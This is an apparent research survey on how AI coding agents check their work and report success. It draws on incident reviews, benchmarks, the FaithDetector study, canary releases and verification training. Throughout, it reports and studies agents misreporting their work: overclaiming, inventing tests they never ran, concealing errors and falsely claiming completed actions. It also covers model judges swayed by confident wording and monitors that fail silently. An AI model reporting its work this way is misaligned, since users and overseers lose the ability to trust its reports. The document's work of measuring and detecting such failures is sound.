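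In a review of the first 15 incidents, Wu found that the health rules in place before each incident would have fully caught none of them, though they might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the rules missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. Rules added afterward would largely or fully prevent 13 of the incidents from happening again.

### An automated reader of the output

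A person reading the output had found many failures, so the next step was to automate some of that reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an observer that checks the text the system sends its user for fail-plausible content. Five fixed rules first search for signs taken from past incidents, such as an HTTP error code in a news digest. If a rule fires, a language model reviews the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation that does not appear in the text, and drops the finding if no quotations remain.

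| Test of the fixed rules | Result |
|---|---|
| False outputs based on known incidents | Caught 6 of 6 |
| False outputs of kinds the rules were not designed for | Caught 0 of 4 |
| Legitimate outputs | Flagged 0 of 4 |

The first result is unsurprising, since the rules came from those incidents. Sabotage validation also showed that each of those rules was necessary, because the observer missed each case when Wu disabled the rule meant for it. The samples are very small, so even with no false alarms on four legitimate outputs, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 53%.

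The four missed cases included an invented conference acceptance, which a reader can't tell from a real one without knowing the facts. Wu hopes the language model will eventually detect such cases. But by default, the model receives a text only after a fixed rule has fired, so it would not have received these four.

The observer also could not have detected most of the earlier incidents. Of 24 incidents that Wu labeled, including the original 22, three were fully visible to it, five were partly visible, and 16 had produced no text for it to read. A person reading the output still caught about 70% of the failures, probably because they also noticed when expected messages were missing, which a program that only reads the messages it receives cannot do. One of the remarks Wu quotes is a complaint that the previous day's analysis had not arrived.

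In live use, the observer raised a false alarm on its first day, over star ratings that repeated across about ten legitimate sources. Wu fixed the rule. The observer then raised no alarms during a 26-day trial, the 12 recorded days after its verdicts began to count, or the 56 daily records that followed. This is good evidence that false alarms had become rare, but without any alarms, the observer's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is undefined. Wu had committed in advance to reporting a quiet period this way instead of as a success.

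The system still had faults during that quiet period. On August 18, the operator noticed two false source ratings in a nightly digest, both of the kind the observer was supposed to catch. A sixth rule based on them was added the same day. Again, a person had found the new pattern, and the software could then check for it.

The observer also had ten silent failures of its own up to the end of the study, and an eleventh came to light later. Four of them show how varied they were:

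- It read the first 2,000 characters of a long text, saw its own excerpt end in the middle of a word, and reported that the text was cut off.
- Its automated tests added invented failures to the live record about three times a day for roughly two months.
- On the day its verdicts were supposed to start affecting quality scores, it added them too late in the process. Its reports stated that the scores included them, but no score changed.
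- It twice accused a working filter for duplicate links of failing.

The observer caught none of the ten during normal operation. They came to light mainly when people read its reports skeptically or when its code was audited. One surfaced when Wu checked the switch for the new mode before using it and found that it was not connected.

Later audits examined what each of the system's checks would report if the thing it checked had already failed. One program was supposed to verify a log of the system's actions, but it returned "ok" even if someone had deleted the whole log. An alert for a complete loss of the language models searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert's unit test passed because it supplied the phrase itself. Cutting off the models in a test environment would have exposed the mistake, since no alert would have appeared.

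## When is a wrong report of success dishonest?

In the Incident-Arena task with the recurring fault, an agent reported a database repaired because one test write had succeeded. It was wrong, but it had some reason to believe what it reported. Other agents report tests that they never ran, or leave out an error that they saw. In the 20-copy example, an agent could wrongly report success in any of these ways:

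| | What the agent did | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistake on good evidence** | Sent 59 requests over separate connections, all of which happened to miss the broken copy | "All 20 copies work. I sent 59 separate requests, and all succeeded" |
| **Overclaim** | Sent one request, which succeeded | "All 20 copies work" |
| **Invented check** | Sent one request, which succeeded | "I tested all 20 copies, and they work" |
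| **Concealed failure** | Sent several requests, one of which returned an error | "All 20 copies work" |

### Belief, truth and negligence

*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems say, calls a speaker honest if it says what it believes and truthful if what it says is true. All four reports in the table are untrue. The report that was mistaken despite good evidence is still honest, and the concealed failure is dishonest if the agent understood the error it saw. For the other two, the answer depends on what the agent believed, which is hard to establish for a language model. A log shows what evidence the agent received but not what it concluded. For example, an agent that reports a test it never ran may have lost track of a long session and believed it ran the test.

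A system that comes to believe convenient falsehoods can repeat them honestly, a loophole that *Truthful AI* calls strategic delusion. A coding agent that stops testing as soon as the results look good would be an example, because it never learns anything it would have to hide.

The paper therefore suggests a standard that does not depend on belief. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have known this. For a work report, the test is how likely the claim was to be false given the agent's evidence. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that one copy missed the new configuration. After one successful request, the chance is still 29%, which is too high for an unqualified assurance about almost any service. After 59 successful requests, it is 2%, which might be acceptable for a hobby website but not for a stockbroker's trading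 software.

The overclaim is negligent by this standard because the agent could have read all 20 configurations. Even without access to them, it could have reported that it sent only one request. An invented check does more harm, since a user who believes the agent tested every copy has less reason to test any of them.

An agent can conceal a failure without saying anything false. If it reports only that its last three requests succeeded, the report may be true, but the user does not learn about the error that came before them. A standard for work reports therefore has to cover omissions as well as false statements.

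### Can an agent that never looked report honestly that all is well?

Suppose the agent runs the rollout command, which finishes without an error, and then reports that the service works even though it has not sent the service any requests.

This report is arguably honest, because the agent believes it and rollouts that finish normally usually work. People often make such claims, as when they post a letter and say it is on its way. An agent that had to confirm everything it relied on would never finish. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) accepted a claim of this kind in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. An agent had reported that an installation command created a file. It never checked for the file afterward, but the file had not existed before, and the command had succeeded and normally creates it.

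A wrong report of success is arguably dishonest if the agent never tested the service, even if it sincerely believes the service works. A user who reads "the service works" in a work report takes it as a finding. The agent has a record of its own commands, which includes no test, so its report gives the user a false impression of its evidence. Similarly, a mechanic may sincerely tell a customer that the brakes are fine, but the customer will feel deceived on learning that nobody tested them. And if not checking were an excuse, an agent could make its reports more honest by checking less.

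Reporting success without testing seems harder to defend as honest when the user would expect a test. An agent that never checked can honestly report an expectation, such as "the rollout finished, so the service should work, but I have not sent it a request", as long as it doesn't present that expectation as a test result. Reporting that a file is present after a successful installation is easier to defend, because the installation nearly guarantees it, whereas one copy of a service may still be running the old configuration after a rollout finishes.

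### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for problems that a developer had objected to. They found 16,118, and in 23% of them the agent had misreported its own work. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems of all kinds became rarer. The growth may reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of the problems than in code editors. Within each setting, the rise could be due to chance.

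Yang and colleagues started from these cases of misreporting and kept those in which the agent, once challenged, admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. They call a claim about the agent's work unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support, so they did not have to decide what the agent believed. They could classify 339 claims:

| Category | Claims | Example |
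|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one function for a loss of sound without ruling out other causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

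(A few claims fall into more than one category.)

One of the misattributed results closely resembles a gray failure. After pushing a fix, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but the result named an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started, so the service was healthy by the check's measure but lacked the fix.

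In another case, a user's plugin for OpenCode, a coding agent, was supposed to start without hanging. The agent rebuilt the plugin and started it outside OpenCode, using a mock client in place of the real services, which took 19 milliseconds. It told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung when the user tried it. "Should" expressed some doubt, but the agent also assured the user that the plugin would not hang, which a test without OpenCode could not support. This is one of 56 claims in which an agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked, a mistake Saltzer and colleagues warned about in 1984.

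Most of the 339 claims look like overclaims. The agents had usually made real edits and run real tests, and only 13 claims misstated whether or when an action happened or what it changed. But the sample contains only claims that a user noticed and the agent later admitted, so it may underrepresent inventions.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) looked for invented claims directly by comparing agents' final messages with their command logs. It counted runs in which an agent claimed passing tests without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the other agents never did. Eighteen runs are too few to show that the behavior is rare, since an agent that never did any of these could still have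 a true rate of up to 15%.

Yang and colleagues estimated how common unfaithful claims are by sampling reports at random instead of starting from complaints. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37% includes wrong counts and wrong explanations, so it is not the share of reports that falsely announced success. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the results may differ for private company projects.

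A claim can also fail a check because the agent described real work inaccurately. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) checked ten fixes that an agent on their own platform had marked "PASS", and could not confirm four in the file the agent had named. Two of these were in a different file, and a third was in a file of the same name in another directory. The researchers could not reproduce their own negative verdict on the fourth. So none of the four shows that the agent invented a fix, although a user who looked in the files it named would not have found the first three.

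### Comparing claims with records

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a work report before anyone acts on it. The model receives the report and the record of the session up to that point, including every command and its output. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict. For each one, it checks four things, based on the categories in the table: whether the agent described its observations correctly, whether the evidence is about the same thing as the claim, whether the work covers everything the agent claimed, and whether the evidence supports any explanation the agent gives. It then labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes the evidence.

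As a baseline, the same model got the same material and the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The researchers compared both with their own labels for 2,356 claims in 409 of the sampled reports:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged | 87% | 60% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 91% | 79% |
| Faithful claims that it wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |

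FaithDetector scored 93% and the baseline 80% on macro-F1, which combines these errors for both kinds of claim. In one report, the agent claimed "infinite scroll" for a list that loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this and the baseline did not. FaithDetector also flagged the claim about the installed file, because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there.

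These rates imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful, and that about 97% of the claims FaithDetector did not flag were faithful. The average report had about six claims, so if errors were independent, a report with no flags would have an 18% chance of containing an unfaithful claim. The real chance is probably lower, because unfaithful claims cluster in some reports.

FaithDetector cannot catch a mistaken conclusion drawn from good evidence. The agent that sent 59 requests described its test accurately, so its account matches its log even though one copy is broken. FaithDetector also cannot catch a mistake caused by a tool returning a plausible wrong value, because the log contains that value too.

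### False success, and why model judges missed it

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of the system. In tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a program then inspects the database. An agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. In AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for tasks such as payments and email, then record whether they succeeded.

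| Benchmark | Failed runs | Share in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

The AppWorld figure comes from old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and leaves out runs in which the agent recorded no result. All four figures are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often a claim of success is false. In tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded and another 616 were false successes. If the agent claimed success in every successful run, about 7% of its success claims were false.

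Unlike in the other tasks, the simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check the state of the system independently. An outside observer may therefore discourage false claims or expose them in time for the agent to correct them. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks had such an observer, and it produced only 15 false successes.

The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani found that Qwen's written reasoning typically contained an argument that an action should have worked, followed by a claim that it had, without a check. This resembles strategic delusion, but it does not show that the model had reason to suspect a failure.

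Developers often use a second language model to judge whether an agent completed its task. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench and measured how often they rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a real success. The best result was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, and providing a full description of the correct outcome did not improve it. The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. They rated runs that ended with words like "successfully" as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, even when both had failed.

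The judges' scores on AppWorld, which were also no better than 54%, are weak evidence against them because the task was to separate false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that recognized every failure would still score about 50%.

Simple programs that count words and word pairs did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Reviewing the 10% of runs that one such program ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. However, these programs depend on the vocabulary of one kind of task and did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks. Rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both programs and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

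All five judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. FaithDetector's results suggest that a newer model can do much better, at least when it checks each claim against the record. But FaithDetector judged whether the record supported a claim, not whether the database had changed.

### What developers measure

Anthropic measures some of this behavior before it releases a model and publishes the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. A single honesty score would hide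 the fact that a model can make fewer unsupported claims of success while becoming more willing to state a known falsehood.

Other tests concern what an agent discloses about its code. Anthropic came close to measuring concealed failures when it found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 gives the rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The improvement is large, but the test does not estimate how often users receive such summaries. Anthropic also scored Claude Mythos Preview from 0 to 10 on six qualities in coding tasks, including honesty. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, puts its honesty score at 10.0 when it had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), so the test cannot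 detect further improvement under that condition.

### What to report when the evidence is partial

Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success identify the version it concerns, the conditions of the test, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. In the 20-copy example, an agent that sent one request could meet this standard in a few sentences:

| Part of the report | In the 20-copy example | A disputed claim that it would have corrected |
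|---|---|---|
| What the agent observed | "One request returned the correct answer." | "All clean", based on a line of output that showed only that a code checker had run |
| From where | "I sent it through the public address, and copy 7 answered." | The plugin "should start normally", based on a test with a mock client |
| On which version | "Copy 7 is running the new configuration." | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health result for older code |
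| What it did not test | "I have not checked the other 19 copies." | "All changes are in place", based on a successful build, when some controls on the page were unchanged |

For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the 19-millisecond test with the mock client and adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user then has the useful result and knows what to try next.

The last row is the hardest to get right. An agent can list only the gaps it knows about, and the one that reported all changes in place may not have known that the page had other controls. An agent can also list too many gaps, since no agent tests everything. *Truthful AI* accepts stated uncertainty as a way to avoid negligent falsehoods but warns that too many caveats make statements less useful. A sensible rule is to mention an untested condition if the user would otherwise assume the agent had tested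 it and a failure there would change what the user does next. The other 19 copies meet both criteria.

A cautious correction can also remove true information. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one, a button on a chart. Withdrawing the whole claim would have made the report faithful, but the user would no longer have known about the six places the agent did update. It would be better to report both the six updates and the missed button.

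*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists several tools that make such reports easier to check by linking each claim to the command output that supports it. A link like this would have shown the older version number next to the words "deployed and healthy". It would not reveal an error that the agent left out, so the agent also has to report failures it saw and could not explain, even if its last test passed.

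## What should an agent check before it reports that a system works?

An agent could go through the eight steps below before it reports that a service works. They combine practices from separate lines of work, and none of the studies behind them tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Fault it exposes | Cost | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm which version and configuration each copy runs | A copy that the rollout missed | Seconds; needs access to every copy | All the copies share the same wrong setting |
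| 2. Repeat the user's failing action from the user's position | A repair that works only inside the system | Seconds; needs a test account; may have real effects | A fault on a copy that the request doesn't reach |
| 3. Spread requests over copies, regions and customer groups, on fresh connections | A fault that affects only some users | Minutes; needs several accounts and locations; adds traffic | A group that nobody thought to include |
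| 4. Compare error rates and delays with a healthy baseline | Slowness and occasional errors | Minutes to hours; needs separate measurements for each copy | A fault that affects the baseline too |
| 5. Break something on purpose | A check that cannot fail | Minutes to hours; needs a test environment | Faults unlike the planted one |
| 6. Look again under load and after a restart | A repair that does not last | Minutes to days; can disrupt the service | A fault that appears after the agent stops looking |
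| 7. Find an observer that does not share the agent's assumptions | A misunderstanding of the request | Often a person's time | Anything that observer cannot see |
| 8. Record "denied", "timed out" and "empty" as different results | A check that never ran | Almost nothing | A well-formed wrong answer |

### Finding the copy that the rollout missed

Suppose that copy 14 of the 20 still has the old configuration. If each copy can report the configuration it has loaded, the first step will show 19 copies with the new configuration and one with the old, and the agent can correct copy 14 immediately. The agent should also confirm the program's version, because the same setting can have different effects in different versions. At Knight Capital, according to the SEC, the new code reused a flag that had once activated the obsolete feature, so the server that the technician had missed still ran the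 obsolete code when it received orders with this flag.

The agent should try the user's failing action both before and after the fix. Before the fix, all 20 copies have the old configuration, so the action fails every time, which shows that it can reveal the fault. After the fix, it fails only if the request reaches copy 14. If the action has real effects, such as charging a card, the agent needs a test account or the user's permission.

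While copy 14 is broken, 59 requests over fresh connections would return about three errors on average. If the agent can address each copy directly, it needs only 20 requests, one to each copy. It should also send at least one request from each region and customer group, which is enough to find a fault that affects everyone in that region or group.

The remaining steps look for faults that would still be there after the agent had corrected copy 14.

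### Comparing with a healthy baseline

Engineers often test a new version of a service by releasing it to a small part of the service for a limited time. They compare this part, called the canary, with the rest of the service, called the control, which still runs the old version.

The comparison works only if each group is measured separately. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a canary receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests, but the error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Combining many measures into one score can also hide a fault. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool, warns that a group of measures can pass even though one of them fails.

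*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google service that makes this comparison for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, for example in crashes or errors. It needs at least five minutes of data, and changes to a service with little traffic would need more. If the 20 copies together receive one request per second, a canary of one copy gets 15 requests in five minutes. A fault that affects 5% of requests would then have a 46% chance of causing no errors.

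Comparing the service before and after a change is simpler, but Google considers this risky because traffic varies with the time of day and the day of the week. An unrelated fault can also occur around the time of the change. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that failed to start on more than 200 Azure clusters around the time of an operating-system update. Defective firmware caused the failures, which had begun before the update. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, partly because programs can behave differently just after they start.

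In the 20-copy example, the old version is the broken one. If the agent tried its fix on one copy first and compared that canary with the other 19, the canary could fail half its requests and still look like a great improvement. The agent needs a healthy baseline, such as measurements from before the fault appeared, or a fixed limit on errors. For Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues measured each application in a healthy state before any trial and used those measurements to set their limits.

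Companies report good results from monitoring releases in this way. Gandalf, the Azure system that Li and colleagues built, stops a release if it seems to be causing faults. Over eight months, it caught 155 critical failures in releases of the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Of the releases it flagged, 92.4% were bad, and no bad release of this software caused a high-impact outage. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

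Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that teams that don't use it have noticeably more of them. But the teams that use it may be more careful in other ways. To measure the benefit, its developers considered ignoring some failed comparisons, but decided that even this would not give a clear answer.

### Checking that the tests can fail

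Mutation testing is a systematic way to find what a set of tests would miss. A tool generates many altered versions of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign turned into a minus. If any test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. A mutant that survives points to behavior that no test checks. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score.

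Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined whether the artificial faults used in mutation testing, called mutants, are related to real ones. They studied 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed, in code that existing tests already ran. For about 70% of the bugs, the old tests missed at least one mutant in the affected lines that the tests submitted with the fix caught. A developer who had seen that mutant earlier might have written the missing test and found the bug.

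The study took more than 33 million test runs, most of them covering many tests. In everyday use, Google reduces the computation by altering only lines that a developer has just changed and creating one mutant per line.

Mutation testing is less useful for faults like the one in the 20-copy example. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the bugs that no mutant matched and could think of no suitable kind of mutation for 23 of them, including subtle changes to configuration. An agent can instead use sabotage validation on a test service. It can also run its comparison script on the real service before the rollout, when the script should report 20 old configurations.

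Tests written by agents especially need checking. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed descriptions of 165 programs and asked them to write tests without seeing the programs. The best agent used Claude Opus 5. On average, 96% of its tests correctly passed on the real program, but they detected only 55.5% of the mutants, which are versions of the program with deliberately introduced faults. One test requested a script for Elvish, a command-line program, and checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. A mutant that returned a script for a different program passed this test.

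Most of these mutants were hard to detect, since only one of the benchmark's own tests killed each of them. The agents' tests might catch a larger share of ordinary faults. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared Claude's tests with those of established projects such as Django and found Claude's no weaker, so people's tests may have similar gaps.

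An agent should not aim for a perfect mutation score, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program and no test can kill them. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a system at Meta that uses one agent to plant faults, a second to identify these equivalent mutants, and a third to write tests for the rest.

### Looking again later

If the agent corrected copy 14 of the service but not the stored configuration, copy 14 could go back to its old configuration when it restarts. The agent can test for this by restarting the copies one at a time, so that the other 19 keep serving customers, and then checking all 20 again.

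Many performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a check at a quiet hour can miss them. The agent could generate artificial load, but Google warns that this can be dangerous. A billing system under test might charge real customers' cards. Waiting for the next busy period is safer but slower.

Some faults take even longer to appear. Gandalf runs a quick analysis of the hour before and after each release and a slower one that covers 30 days. In one case, the slower analysis detected a fault more than 32 hours after the release. An agent with a one-hour session could not have seen it, so agents should report how long they watched the service.

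### Evidence that does not depend on the agent's understanding

A second model is usually the easiest observer to add, but it may miss the same faults. When Egashira and colleagues combined the tests from three models, the tests killed 59% of mutants, only slightly more than the 54% killed by Opus 5's tests alone. If the three models had missed mutants independently, the combined figure would have been about 82%.

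An agent may get better evidence by comparing a system's outputs with its inputs. At Knight Capital, the order-routing system turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving this system with those entering it. Such a control could have exposed the fault without any information about the new feature or the obsolete code.

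For the 20-copy service, the agent could check the load balancer's error records or ask the user who requested the correction. The user might also notice that the agent misread the request, for example by setting the time limit to 30 milliseconds instead of 30 seconds. But users take time to reply and can report only what they notice.

### When a check returns no answer

Suppose the agent has corrected copy 14 and queries all 20 copies for their configuration, but copy 9 is too overloaded to respond. A script that counts only old configurations would return zero, which looks like a pass. The correct result is "19 new, 1 timed out".

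Google's canary service returns a separate verdict, "NONE", when it cannot reach a conclusion. Incident-Arena is stricter and fails a repair if any evidence is missing or malformed. An agent should not count a timeout as a pass, though it need not treat one as proof of a fault.

### When more checking wastes effort or does harm

The experiment described in *Beyond Code Generation*, in which asking agents for more or fewer tests made no significant difference, also measured the cost. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, gave four models from 2025 the same 500 software issues under ordinary instructions and under instructions to write new test files or not to write any:

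| Model | Changed instruction | Issues solved | Change in text the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359, then 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371, then 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317, then 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300, then 291 | −33% |

The additional tests may have been useful even though there was no significant difference in issues solved. The agents could still run each project's existing tests, and the results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. The same model wrote the additional tests and the repair, so the tests probably shared many of the repair's mistakes. A different kind of evidence might help more, but this experiment did not test that.

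Checks can also do damage. A restart, a load test or a planted fault can cause an outage. False alarms prompt needless repairs, and in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment some of those repairs broke working code. Li and colleagues add that false alarms block harmless releases, waste developers' time and make developers distrust the monitor. At Google, people have ignored a correct warning and released a broken version because they distrusted the canary service.

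Retries can also weaken a monitor. Google's canary service uses past results to learn what is normal for each program. If a team keeps retrying a dangerous change, the service eventually stops flagging it.

### When to stop

An agent can decide whether another check is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the loss it might prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the system is still broken, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the fault, and *L* the cost of a false "it works". The check costs *c* in time and risk. On a working system, it raises a false alarm with probability *a*, and each false alarm costs *F*. The check is worth running if

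*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*aF*.

The agent should stop when no remaining check meets this condition. In this illustration for the 20-copy service, the costs and most of the probabilities are invented, and there are no false alarms:

| Next check | Chance that the system is still broken | Chance that the check reveals the fault | Cost of the check | Worth running if a false "it works" would cost more than |
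|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 20 configurations, after one successful request | 29% | 100% | $1 | About $3.50 |
| Restart the copies and test under load, after all 20 match | 2% | 50% | $20 | $2,000 |
| Watch the service for two days, after that test passes | 1% | 50% | $500 | About $100,000 |

For a hobby website, the agent could stop after reading the configurations. For an online shop that might lose $10,000, it should also do the restart and load test. For a stockbroker's trading software, it should arrange for someone or something to watch the service for days.

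The value of *d* depends on what the agent has already checked. It is zero when the agent repeats a deterministic check on an unchanged system.

An agent rarely knows *p* or *L*. An organization could estimate *p* from how often the agent's earlier reports were wrong. The owner of the service should set *L*, because an agent that chose *L* itself could always justify stopping early.

### What the surrounding software should enforce

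An agent can repeat the user's action, vary its requests and test its own scripts, but it cannot grant itself access, monitor the system after its session ends or act as its own independent observer.

The deployment system should report the version and configuration that each copy has loaded. The agent's tools should label denied, timed-out and empty results, so that the agent doesn't have to guess what a blank reply means. A separate monitoring service should compare the new version with a baseline and keep watching for faults that take time to appear. Google's canary service, for example, only observes, and a different tool makes the change and acts on the verdict.

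*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes that an agent's report can mark an attempt only as "outcome ready", and that the work is complete only when independently observed evidence confirms it. Each verdict applies to one version of the work, the checker and the environment, so if the agent edited the configuration again after the 20 copies had passed, the earlier verdict would no longer apply.

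Jarmak also distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping anything, from an effective gate, which can block the release. The broken release at Google went out because people could disregard the canary's result. But if nobody could overrule a gate, every false alarm would block a repair. A reasonable compromise is to let a named person overrule the gate and record the reason, but not to let the agent whose work is being checked do so.

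## Which verification habits can be trained?

A deployment system can list the configuration of every copy without the agent's help. Deciding which customers' requests to test, or whether the evidence is strong enough to report success, takes judgment that the agent has to learn. Developers can teach this judgment in two main ways. In fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example runs. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely.

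### Practicing on one's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues, who found that agents' first checks missed about four in ten wrong solutions, also developed a way to train better checking. It is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model imitates a stronger "teacher". In the usual form, full-trajectory distillation, the teacher does the whole task, so the student only sees how to check the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from its own. In Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, the student starts the task:

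1. The student works until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same environment, with the record of the student's work. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.
3. The official tests grade the result, and the researchers keep only the runs that pass.
4. They delete the temporary instruction, so that the record matches what the student will see in normal use.
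5. The student trains on these runs. The training loss, which measures how far the student is from the example, covers only the teacher's part, so the student does not learn to repeat its own mistakes.

The instruction covers several of the habits described earlier. The teacher must disregard earlier claims of success and test a service through its public interface, with a fresh process or after a restart if that matters. If a check fails, the teacher must work out whether the fault is in the solution, the check or the environment.

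The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on about 7,500 runs each, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. They tested the models on the 89 terminal tasks from their earlier analysis and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues unlike the training tasks:

| Student | Test | Before training | Full-trajectory distillation | Student-conditioned distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
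| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal tasks | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal tasks | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On the terminal tasks, the new method beat the untrained models by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points and beat full-trajectory distillation by 4.5 to 8.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, full-trajectory distillation made all three models worse, while the new method improved two and made the third slightly worse.

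The paper reports that, on average, the trained models' first solutions improved by 5.5 points, although the loss did not cover that part of the work, and the gain made after the first solution grew from 19.7 to 27.0 points. By these figures, the models turned a net 35% of their wrong first solutions into correct ones, up from 24%. The paper does not report how many errors the models detected in their own work, so they may have detected more, or only repaired more of those they detected.

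In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues varied which model wrote the first part of the training runs for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of the terminal tasks when it had written that part itself, 31.5% and 31.8% when larger Qwen models had, and 29.2% when the teacher had. This supports having a model practice on its own mistakes, but repeated tests of the same model varied enough that the smaller differences could be due to chance.

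### Training a judge, and training recovery

Developers can also train a separate model to judge an agent's work. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained one to read the full record of a coding agent's run and predict whether the result would pass the tests. A stronger model first compared successful and failed runs on the same issue and explained what made the difference. The judge learned to imitate about 10,000 of these explanations. Reinforcement learning on the remaining runs then gave it a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

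The judge's accuracy on 43,445 runs from issues it had not trained on rose from 57% to 66% after imitation and to 78% after reinforcement learning. Since 66% of the runs had succeeded, a judge that approved every run would also have scored 66%. The untrained model came close to doing this, catching only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. The final judge caught 64% of the failed runs and approved 85% of the successful ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by about 2.4.

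The judge may not work as well in other settings. On one of the three sources of test issues, its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 68% it would have scored by approving everything. All the runs came from one model in one agent program. Hu and Chong have not yet tested the judge as a reward for training agents.

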